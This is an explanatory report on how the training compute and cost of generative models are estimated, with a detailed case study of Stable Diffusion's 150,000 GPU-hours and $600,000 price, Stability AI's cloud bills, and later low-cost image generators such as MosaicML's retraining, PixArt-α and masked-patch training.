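# The compute and cost of training frontier generative models, from Stable Diffusion to the models of 2026

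## Measuring a training run: operations, GPU-hours and dollars

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, video or sound. A model's output depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the model's predictions. Large models have billions of parameters or more and learn from trillions of words or image fragments, so training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that perform many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, though Google trains its models on its own chip, the TPU.

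The size of a training run can be measured in arithmetic operations, GPU-hours or dollars. Converting between these units takes only multiplication, but each conversion needs a number that developers often keep private, such as the share of the chips' speed that the run used or what the company paid for the chips. Two people can therefore estimate costs for the same run that differ by a factor of two or more without either making a mistake.

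### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and usually longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Training proceeds in steps, each using one batch of text.

The step begins with the forward pass. The computer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. In each layer it multiplies the list by a matrix (a grid) of parameters, so that every number coming out is a weighted sum of the numbers going in. The last layer gives a prediction, which the computer compares with the token that came next to calculate an error. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and calculates, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter were slightly larger. In the update, the computer moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces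 the error. Then it fetches the next batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) mostly ran 250,000 such steps per model, with about half a million tokens in each batch, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early study of how language models improve with size.

Nearly all the work in the forward and backward passes is matrix multiplication. GPUs suit this well because no entry in the resulting matrix depends on any other, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once. Since the V100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have also had tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. Image generators differ from language models in what they predict, but they train by the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update.

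### FLOP, FLOP/s and GPU-hours

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication ("floating-point" refers to the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed. Many authors write FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the speed, which are easy to confuse because they differ only in the capitalization of the last letter.

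The number of operations a GPU performs equals its speed multiplied by time. NVIDIA's H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the number format most common in training, so it can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, busy or not, so a cluster of 256 GPUs uses 6,144 GPU-hours in a day.

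Two older conventions can confuse readers. Some papers give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Other papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

### Counting operations from the model and its data

If the size of the model and the amount of training data are public, the number of operations follows from them. Take a single parameter in one layer. During the forward pass the computer multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations for each token. The backward pass needs two results at the same spot: how the error depends on the parameter itself, for the update, and how it depends on the input, so that the calculation can continue in the layer below. Each of these again takes one multiplication and one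 addition, so the backward pass costs four operations. The total is six per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in this form, with D written as batch size times number of steps. D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a dataset used twice counts twice. Updating the model also takes a few operations per parameter, but only once per step. With half a million tokens in a step, the extra computation per token is negligible.

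A worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation* provides a check on the rule (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute). The example is the original transformer of 2017, the first of the family of networks to which most language models belong. Adding up the layers one at a time gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and then by 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, gives 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, about two hours of work for one H100 at top speed. Applying the rule to all 213 million of the model's parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over a third too high. The excess comes from about 62 million parameters in the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP, within 3% of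 the layer-by-layer count.

Embeddings make up a much smaller share of a large model, so the choice of which operations to count hardly matters for the biggest runs. It does matter when fitting trends through small models. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent linking compute to model error ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending only on that choice.

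The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention multiplies tokens by other tokens as well as by parameters, so the number of operations per token grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a Meta paper on a code-writing model, gives the missing term as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and L the number of layers. A standard transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so the missing operations equal roughly S/(12d) of the 6ND figure. For a model 8,192 numbers wide that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, this is 8%. At 131,072 tokens it is 133%, and 6ND would miss more than half of the true total. If only a short final stage of training uses texts that long, the error over the whole run stays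 small.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the active parameters, the ones used to process each token. Convolutional networks, common in image generation, apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so using the parameter count as N badly underestimates the number of operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead, at about two operations each in the forward pass, and then multiplying by three as before.

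### Working from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maker's maximum for the chip, and it depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move. NVIDIA lists the NVLink version of its V100 at 15.7 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and 125 trillion for "deep learning", which means 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores. On later chips, each halving of the bits roughly doubles the speed. Slides from NVIDIA (2024) show one processing block of the Blackwell generation doing 4,096 multiply-adds per clock tick at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits. The same slides list the risks of low precision, which include losing accuracy and narrowing the range of values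 a number can take. Epoch AI, at least, counts a FLOP as one FLOP at any precision in its database, so equal totals can represent arithmetic of different precision.

Many of the speeds on NVIDIA's data sheets assume sparsity, a feature that skips some of the multiplications when developers have set a suitable pattern of parameters to zero. Ordinary training is dense, meaning that it does all the multiplications, and it gets half the sparse speed. NVIDIA (2021) prints both figures for the A100. For the H100, the main column gives only the sparse speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second, and a footnote explains that the speed without sparsity is half that. For Blackwell, NVIDIA gives the sparse total for a board of eight GPUs. Using a sparse speed in the formula doubles the estimate for a dense training run.

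| Chip | NVIDIA's 16-bit figure | Dense peak per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Most FLOP in one GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (NVLink) | 125 trillion | 125 | 4.5 × 10^17 |
| A100 | 312 trillion dense, 624 sparse | 312 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| H100 (SXM) | 1,979 trillion, sparse | 989 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 trillion for eight, sparse | 2,250 | 8.1 × 10^18 |

Speed also varies between versions of the same chip. The H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot is about a quarter slower than the SXM module in the table, and the Blackwell GPUs in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks reach 2,500 trillion FLOP/s each. The next generation, Rubin, is now going into full production with a preliminary rating of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. By dense 16-bit speed, one B200 equals about 2.3 H100s.

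No run reaches peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among their circuits. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs, and cites 43% to 52% for a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to raise utilisation on large language models. Large distributed runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

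Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on assumptions, as with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI said that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and got 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had not stated the precision. If the run used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the estimate would be eight times smaller.

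This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. When the size of the model, the data, the chips and the hours are all public, analysts can check the two methods against each other, and dividing the operation count by what the chips could have done at peak gives the utilisation. When almost nothing is public, they rely on reports about the developer's hardware or on benchmark scores. To estimate compute from benchmark scores, they fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of about 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is labelled speculative.

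### From GPU-hours to dollars

The simplest way to price a training run is to multiply its GPU-hours by a cloud provider's hourly rental rate, though that rate depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an H100 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of actual deals and a median advertised price of $3.53. At the lower rate and 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours and costs $190,000. This is roughly consistent with *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which used cloud prices from December 2023 to put the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

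Many of the largest developers own their chips, or rent them under private agreements, and for an owner the cloud price is the wrong one. The chips are still there when the run ends. What the owner has used up is part of their value, and the amortised cost is that part. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated it from the rate at which newer chips make older ones less valuable. On their assumptions a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year, and the cost of a run is approximately

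value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The value of a chip here includes its share of the server and the network, and electricity comes on top. The 0.32 amounts to writing the hardware off in about three years.

Estimates from cloud prices came out about twice as high on average as amortised ones. Both are valid, but they measure different things. The cloud estimate is what an outsider without chips would pay to repeat the run, including the provider's margin. The amortised figure is what the run cost a company that used the same chips for other work before and afterwards. If the chips stand idle after the run, that figure is too low. The purchase price of the whole cluster is far higher than either estimate, and it affects who can afford to train such a model at all. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind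 GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the final run, including electricity, was $40 million.

### An example: 1,000 GPUs for 30 days

Suppose a company trains a language model on 1,000 B300 GPUs for 30 days. The B300 is a Blackwell chip with the same dense 16-bit speed as the B200.

Running 1,000 GPUs 24 hours a day for 30 days takes 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours, or 2.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. At a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the training compute is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be 1.7 × 10^24 at 30% utilisation and 2.9 × 10^24 at 50%. By the 6ND rule, 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 3.9 trillion tokens.

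In late November 2026, the B300's implied rental price was $10.85 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the run costs $7.8 million.

If the company owns the chips, it needs 125 servers with eight GPUs each. Esaitech, a reseller, lists these from $460,000 each in *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers*. All 125 cost $57.5 million, or about $71 million with the 23% that Cottier and colleagues add for the network between servers. The run's share of this is $1.9 million by the formula above. Electricity adds about $140,000, if each GPU draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling, and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. The run therefore costs the owner about $2.0 million.

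The gap is nearly fourfold, much wider than the average in the 2024 study. This is probably partly because the starting price of a sparsely equipped server leaves out things a buyer needs, like the building and staff. But rents also look high. At $10.85 an hour, a tenant pays the full purchase price of a GPU, including its share of the server and network, in about nine months.

### What a "training cost" may include

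All the sums so far cover one run. When a company or a newspaper gives a "training cost", it may mean that or something much broader, made up of some or all of these:

- The final training run, the one that produced the released model. Most published estimates stop here.
- Experiments, failed runs, fine-tuning and evaluation. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, a range they based on a handful of earlier models and on Meta's AI infrastructure.
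- Data, meaning licences, collection and cleaning, and pay for the people who write or grade examples. Neither method of estimating compute captures any of this.
- Staff. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the amortised cost of development. Without their company shares the range falls to 19% to 33%.
- Energy, at 2% to 6% for the same four models. Cloud rent normally includes it already, so adding it to a rental estimate counts it twice.
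- Serving the model to users. This is a running cost, and most accounts keep it apart from training, but it falls on the same kind of chips. Answering needs only the forward pass, about 2 × N operations per token, so a dense model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it trained on.

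## Stable Diffusion: 150,000 GPU-hours and $600,000

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, generates images from written descriptions. Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway led the work. Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing, which it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anyone could download the parameters and run the model on a good home graphics card, while its main rivals, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, ran only on their owners' servers. The developers reported that training took 150,000 GPU-hours, and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive at the time, put the cost at $600,000.

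### Where the number comes from

Mostaque gave the cost of training Stable Diffusion on Twitter in 2022. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, the team used 256 NVIDIA A100s in the cloud for about 150,000 hours, which Mostaque valued at about $600,000 at market price. These must be GPU-hours, since 150,000 hours of elapsed time would be about 17 years.

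Rombach and Esser of CompVis, the Munich research group, give the same number of hours in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a technical description that accompanies the model's parameters. They entered the hours in an online calculator that converts hours, chip type and location into carbon emissions, in this case 11,250 kilograms of CO2. They list the hours under version 1 as a whole, which has four checkpoints (saved states of the model), v1-1 to v1-4. Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BK-SDM*, a study of how to shrink the model, assign the same total, 6,250 A100-days, to v1-4 alone. The two original sources agree, but both are statements from the people behind the model, not billing records.

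At $600,000 for 150,000 GPU-hours, the training cost $4 per GPU-hour. On 256 GPUs, that many GPU-hours take a little over 24 days. This fits Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which says the training took place over "the last month" on Ezra-1, the company's cluster of 4,000 A100s. The run must have used only a small part of that cluster, which could supply about 2.9 million GPU-hours in a month.

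The price is less certain than the hours, and Stability AI may have paid less than the market rate. In the newsletter *Import AI 328*, Clark (2023) gave the original price as around $300,000, also citing Mostaque on Twitter. Clark did not break the figure down, but it equals 150,000 hours at $2 an hour. That rate was realistic, since engineers at MosaicML, a company that trained models for customers, used about $2 per A100-hour to calculate the cost of their own version of the model.

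### How latent diffusion saves compute

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise from them. In a training step, the computer takes a picture x, creates random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t × x + σ_t × ε

The computer picks a number t at random from 1 to 1,000, and t sets the proportions of picture and noise, α_t and σ_t. At low t the picture is nearly intact, and at high t it is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture x_t, t and the caption, and predicts the noise ε. The error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and runs the network 25 times or more, removing some of the noise each time.

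In most earlier diffusion models, x was the picture itself. A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture contains 786,432 numbers, and the network had to process them all in every forward and backward pass. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, that the most powerful of these models took 150 to 1,000 V100-days to train. They argued that much of this computation was wasted, because most of the information in a digital picture is detail that people cannot see.

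They solved this by splitting the training in two. First they trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The training error measured how different the rebuilt picture would look to a person. A third network, which learned to tell rebuilt patches from real ones, kept the results from turning blurry. Once the autoencoder was finished, they fixed its parameters and trained the diffusion model entirely on latents. After that, the decoder is needed only when someone generates a picture, and it runs once, at the end.

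Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers for each position. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with 16,384 numbers in all, 48 times fewer than in the original.

Rombach and colleagues tested how far pictures can be shrunk before quality suffers. They trained six models with shrinking factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32, each with about 390 million parameters and for two million steps on a single A100. They scored the models with FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The factor-8 model finished 38 points better than the pixel model. Much of that lead may come from training on more data, since the factor-8 model used 64 pictures per step and the pixel model only 7, but the smaller grid is what allowed more pictures per step on the same computing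 budget. At factor 32, quality stopped improving early because the encoder had discarded too much of the picture.

Training a latent model took about a third as much compute as training the best pixel model of the time. ADM, an OpenAI model, took 916 V100-days to learn to generate pictures in the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A latent model with a factor of 4 took the equivalent of 271 V100-days and scored slightly better (an FID of 10.56 against 10.94). Rombach and colleagues had trained it on an A100 and counted one A100-day as 2.2 V100-days. Its grid had one-sixteenth as many positions as the picture had pixels, so the reduction in compute was much smaller than the reduction in size.

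### The network and its training

The part of Stable Diffusion that learns to remove noise is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in several stages and then enlarges it again. Direct connections between stages of the same size preserve fine detail. The U-Net has 860 million parameters, and the text encoder and image decoder bring the total to 1.03 billion. The text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, which the U-Net uses at each position in the grid through attention.

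Rombach and Esser trained the U-Net on 2,048 pictures per step. Each of the 256 GPUs handled four pictures at a time and did this twice before each update. Multiplying the steps on the model card by 2,048 gives the number of pictures at each stage, with repeats:

| Checkpoint | Steps | Resolution | Pictures processed | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first part | 237,000 | 256 × 256 | 485 million | Web pictures with English captions |
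| v1-1, second part | 194,000 | 512 × 512 | 397 million | Pictures of at least 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| v1-2, from v1-1 | 515,000 | 512 × 512 | 1,055 million | Pictures with a high predicted score for beauty and probably no watermark |
| v1-3, from v1-2 | 195,000 | 512 × 512 | 399 million | As for v1-2, with 10% of captions removed |
| v1-4, from v1-2 | 225,000 | 512 × 512 | 461 million | A later selection by beauty, with 10% of captions removed |

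Since v1-3 and v1-4 both continue from v1-2, the path to v1-4 has 1,171,000 steps and 2.4 billion pictures. Starting with small pictures saves compute. A picture with a quarter of the pixels takes about a quarter of the work, so the first stage has a fifth of the steps on that path but only about 6% of the operations. Removing some captions trains the network to work without text as well. During generation, the computer can then compare the network's predictions with and without the caption and push the picture further towards the caption.

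### From hours to operations

150,000 GPU-hours at the A100's dense 16-bit peak would provide 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% to 40% utilisation, the run would have taken 5 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Ben Cottier mentioned in an online discussion that Epoch AI's database used 5 × 10^22, the lower end of this range.

That figure is probably five to ten times too high. The size of the network and the number of pictures are both public, so we can count the operations directly. Kim and colleagues measured 339 billion multiply-adds for one forward pass of the U-Net on a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Including the backward pass, training takes six operations for each of these multiply-adds, or 2.0 × 10^12 FLOP per picture. This gives 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the whole path to v1-4, or 5.0 × 10^21 with v1-3 added.

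The 6ND rule underestimates Stable Diffusion's training compute because the U-Net is convolutional. For 860 million parameters and 2.4 billion images, it gives 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is over 300 times too low.

The direct count still leaves out the fixed networks, which also run during training, though only forwards. The text encoder and the image decoder together take 1,247 billion multiply-adds per picture. Training uses the image encoder instead of the decoder, but if the encoder needs as much compute, the fixed networks would bring the total to around 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation would then be between 2% and 7%, far below what is normal for a large run.

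MosaicML's work supports this low figure. In *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, Patel, Yuen and colleagues measured the training speed of Stable Diffusion 2, whose U-Net has the same structure. They calculated that training on 1.1 billion pictures at the lower resolution and 1.7 billion at the higher one would take 21,000 A100-hours. For the U-Net, this is almost exactly as much computation as all the training that led to v1-4. Even at peak speed, 21,000 A100-hours provide only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so training the original U-Net cannot have taken 5 × 10^22. MosaicML reached about 17% utilisation by the direct count, and only after considerable effort to speed up the code.

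Several factors may explain the rest of the 150,000 hours. Processing four pictures at a time is inefficient on an A100, which works better with larger matrices, and Patel and colleagues got some of their speed by processing 16 at a time. They also ran the fixed networks once per picture and stored the results, whereas standard training runs them again every time a picture comes up. The original run may have used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower, but the model card does not give the precision. The 150,000 hours may also include restarts and tests.

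None of this changes the bill, because cloud providers charge by the hour regardless of how many operations the GPUs perform. The better estimate for comparing models by compute is 4 × 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP.

### What the $600,000 leaves out

The autoencoder was cheap to train. Rombach and colleagues report 66 V100-days for one with a downsampling factor of 8. By their conversion rate, that is 720 A100-hours, which would cost less than $3,000 at Mostaque's price.

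Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and then released. Rombach and Esser used the encoder without changing it, so OpenAI bore the cost of training it.

The data were also free for Stability AI. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, had collected over five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Someone then had to run other models over this collection to predict how beautiful each picture was and whether it had a watermark. Early users of Stable Diffusion supplied ratings that helped to train the beauty filter. The owners of the pictures received no licence fees, and one of them, the photo agency Getty Images, sued Stability AI. According to the law firm William Fry, Getty dropped its claims about the training itself in the British case mainly because it could not prove that the training had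 taken place in the United Kingdom. The AWS cluster was abroad. Estimates of training cost do not include legal costs of this kind.

Earlier research added a little to the cost. The main latent diffusion models and autoencoders for which Rombach and colleagues list compute took about 570 V100-days in total. The equivalent A100 time would cost about $25,000 at $4 an hour. This excludes their earlier text-to-image model, which was comparable in size to Stable Diffusion. It had 1.45 billion parameters and trained for 390,000 steps of 680 images each.

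Neither Mostaque nor the model card mentions failed runs. The multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from Cottier and colleagues would put the development cost at $720,000 to $2.4 million at market price, but this is only a rough guide for a small team building on its own published method. After v1-4, Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, and Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch that autumn.

The $600,000 also excludes salaries, and it would be hard to say whose to count. Rombach worked at a university and Esser at another company, and people from LAION, Stability AI and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, also contributed. The Decoder considered research staff and data the real cost drivers, which is plausible for a run this cheap. A handful of experienced engineers would cost more in a year than the $600,000 for 24 days of GPU time.

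### Stability AI's computing bills

The largest omission from the $600,000 figure is the rest of the cluster. The run used 256 of about 4,000 GPUs, and renting all of them for the same 24 days would have cost $9.4 million at $4 per GPU-hour. Stability AI also lent its cluster to open-source projects, so the other GPUs were not necessarily idle. But a company that rents 4,000 GPUs pays for all of them, whether or not it has a good use for each one.

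Stability AI had spent more than $50 million on operations and cloud computing by October 2022, according to a Business Insider report cited in an article on Stability AI's website. The company fell behind on its AWS bills, according to a former employee interviewed for *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024). It cleared the backlog only after the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round in September 2022.

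The problem returned a year later. In October 2023, an internal forecast put Stability AI's computing costs for that year at $99 million, according to a Forbes article cited by Data Center Dynamics. The company had underpaid its July AWS bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill on time. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud provider. Wages and other operating costs came to another $54 million, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*.

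These totals look too high compared with Fortune (2023), which reported that the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll that autumn. Computing and other costs of $153 million a year would be nearly $13 million a month. The unpaid bills may explain part of the gap, if Fortune counted only money the company had actually paid out.

The AWS bill for August also allows a rough estimate of the true hourly price. If the cluster still had 4,000 GPUs and the $7 million covered the whole month, Stability AI was paying about $2.35 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 150,000 hours would have cost about $350,000, close to the figure in Clark's newsletter. The cluster may have grown by then, which would make the rate lower still.

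The forecast for 2023 is 165 times the price of the Stable Diffusion run. By then the company was also serving users and developing models for video, audio, 3D objects, language and code, so the difference is not a hidden cost of Stable Diffusion. Even before the public release, over 10,000 testers were generating 1.7 million pictures a day, according to the Stability AI announcement. At 25 passes of the U-Net per picture, that is about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, which over four months would equal the compute used to train the U-Net. Some of the capacity was also for sale. The 2023 forecast put revenue from reselling computing at $139 million in 2024, about 98% of all revenue.

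Mostaque resigned in March 2024. By December, the new chief executive was saying that the business was growing fast and the company had no more debt, as reported by Hays (2024) in *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*. People later made a similar mistake about the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, confusing the price of one training run with the spending of a whole company.

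### How far the figure reaches

In 2022 a start-up could afford to train a useful image generator. Investors had valued Stability AI at $100 million weeks before its big funding round, and it was behind on its cloud bills when it trained one of the best-known models of the year. The Decoder concluded that training costs alone need not let companies such as OpenAI dominate the field. That was sound for image models of this size, and MosaicML soon strengthened the case by retraining Stable Diffusion for less than $50,000. Besides the $600,000, Stability AI needed years of published research, free data, a free text encoder and a cloud provider willing to wait for payment.

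Mostaque guessed in July 2022 that training the whole DALL-E 2 system had "probably" taken a million A100-hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost $4 million, nearly seven times the price of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque ran a competing company and gave no source. His guess also covers more than Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours do, since it includes a large image encoder and the networks that enlarge the finished pictures. DALL-E 2 was the bigger system, with 5.2 billion parameters in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, but they list no GPU-days for it.

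Frontier language models took far more compute than Stable Diffusion. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seven months after Stable Diffusion. That is about 400 times Epoch AI's database figure for Stable Diffusion, 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and 2,000 to 5,000 times the direct count. The GPT-4 figure is speculative, but even at the bottom of its range, GPT-4 took at least ten times as much compute as Stable Diffusion.

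## Later image and video generators

After 2022, the lowest cost of training a useful image generator fell from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few thousand, while the largest companies moved on to video and spent millions. The low figures depend on the price each developer chose for a GPU-hour, and these developers built on parts that other people had paid for. OpenAI and Google have disclosed too little about their video models for anyone to count the operations used to train them.

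### Retraining Stable Diffusion 2 for under $50,000

Training Stable Diffusion 2 took about 200,000 A100-hours. MosaicML trained a comparable model for $47,700, about an eighth of what 200,000 hours would cost at its rate of $2 per A100-hour. After further work on the code, Patel and colleagues put the cost at under $42,000, or 21,000 A100-hours. That figure excludes evaluation and restarts after hardware failures, so $47,700 better estimates what a buyer would pay.

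MosaicML kept the network and the number of images the same, so the U-Net needed as many operations as before. The savings came from doing less computation outside the U-Net and using each GPU more efficiently.

The main change was to precompute the latents and text embeddings, so that the fixed encoders ran only once for each picture. Patel and colleagues went through their data twice at low resolution and five times at high resolution, so precomputing avoided most of the encoder passes. It also freed GPU memory. Together with 16-bit arithmetic in some layers that normally use 32 bits, this let each GPU process 16 pictures at a time instead of eight. Fixing a memory bug had already raised the number from four to eight.

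The final version of Stable Diffusion 2 uses the average of its parameters over many training steps. Updating this average at every step is slow because the GPU has to read and write every parameter, so MosaicML did it only for the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps. The parameters from all earlier steps together would have had a weight of under 1% in the result. Together with MosaicML's other changes, this made training on 128 GPUs 2.7 times faster.

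MosaicML did not pay to train the two encoders, and it could follow Stability AI's recipe. Training on latents is still useful. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training directly on pixels converges substantially more slowly than training on latents.

### PixArt-α: better captions and fewer pictures

*PixArt-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that needed less training than Stable Diffusion. The model, from Huawei and three universities, is a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters. It trained on 25 million images, whereas Stable Diffusion had processed billions, and it scored a better FID (7.32 against 9.62 for version 1.5).

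Chen and colleagues thought that earlier models learned slowly because they had to learn three things at once: what pictures look like, how words relate to them, and what people find attractive. They split the training into stages. They started with a network that could already generate images of the ImageNet categories, trained it to connect text with pictures, and finished by training it on attractive pictures at high resolution.

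Chen and colleagues also blamed poor captions for inefficient training. Web captions often describe only part of a picture, or something else entirely, and those in the LAION collection contain 6.4 nouns on average. The researchers used LLaVA, a model that describes images, to write new captions for a more varied collection, and these average 29.3 nouns. The network can learn more from each picture with such a caption, so it needs fewer pictures.

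The $28,400 price depends on a questionable conversion between GPUs. The team trained PixArt-α on 64 V100s for about 26 days, or 1,656 V100-days. To compare this with other models, they divided by 2.2, the speed advantage of an A100 when training a U-Net, and got 753 A100-days. But PixArt-α is a transformer, and for transformers they cite an advantage of 5, which would give only about 330 A100-days. The version of *PixArt-α* in the ICLR proceedings gives 675 A100-days and $26,000.

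The comparison also uses two different hourly prices. Chen and colleagues put the original Stable Diffusion run at $320,000, or $2.13 per A100-hour, and their own at $28,400, or $1.57 per A100-hour. As a result, the original run appears to have cost 11 times as much as theirs, although it used only 8 times as much GPU time.

Neither price covers the parts the team took from elsewhere. These include the autoencoder from latent diffusion, LLaVA, and a text encoder with 4.3 billion parameters, seven times as many as the image network.

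### Masking three quarters of the picture

The cheapest of these models cost $1,890 to train. In *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 1.16 billion parameters on 37 million images for 2.6 days on one machine with eight H100s. They report using 3.45 × 10^20 FLOP, which corresponds to about 19% utilisation.

A transformer cuts the latent into small patches and treats each one as a token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of pictures times the number of parameters times the number of patches per picture. To reduce compute without shrinking the network, Sehwag and colleagues removed 75% of the patches at random for most of the training.

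If the program discards most of the patches at the start, the network gets no information about most of the picture. Sehwag and colleagues therefore put a small transformer, the patch-mixer, in front of the main one. It processes all the patches and uses attention to give each patch information about the others. The program discards three quarters of the patches only after this step, so the remaining quarter still carries some information about the whole picture. In a test with a small model, a variant of FID was 3.79 without masking, 16.5 with ordinary masking and 5.03 with the patch-mixer.

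The authors also trained mostly at low resolution:

| Resolution | Patches masked | Steps | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 75% | 250,000 | 1.47 × 10^20 |
| 256 × 256 | none | 30,000 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| 512 × 512 | 75% | 50,000 | 1.18 × 10^20 |
| 512 × 512 | none | 5,000 | 3.5 × 10^19 |

At low resolution, an unmasked step took 2.6 times as many operations as a masked one. The difference is less than fourfold partly because the patch-mixer still processes every patch. A masked step at 512 pixels took four times as many operations as one at 256. The short unmasked stages guard against flaws that masking might leave in the images.

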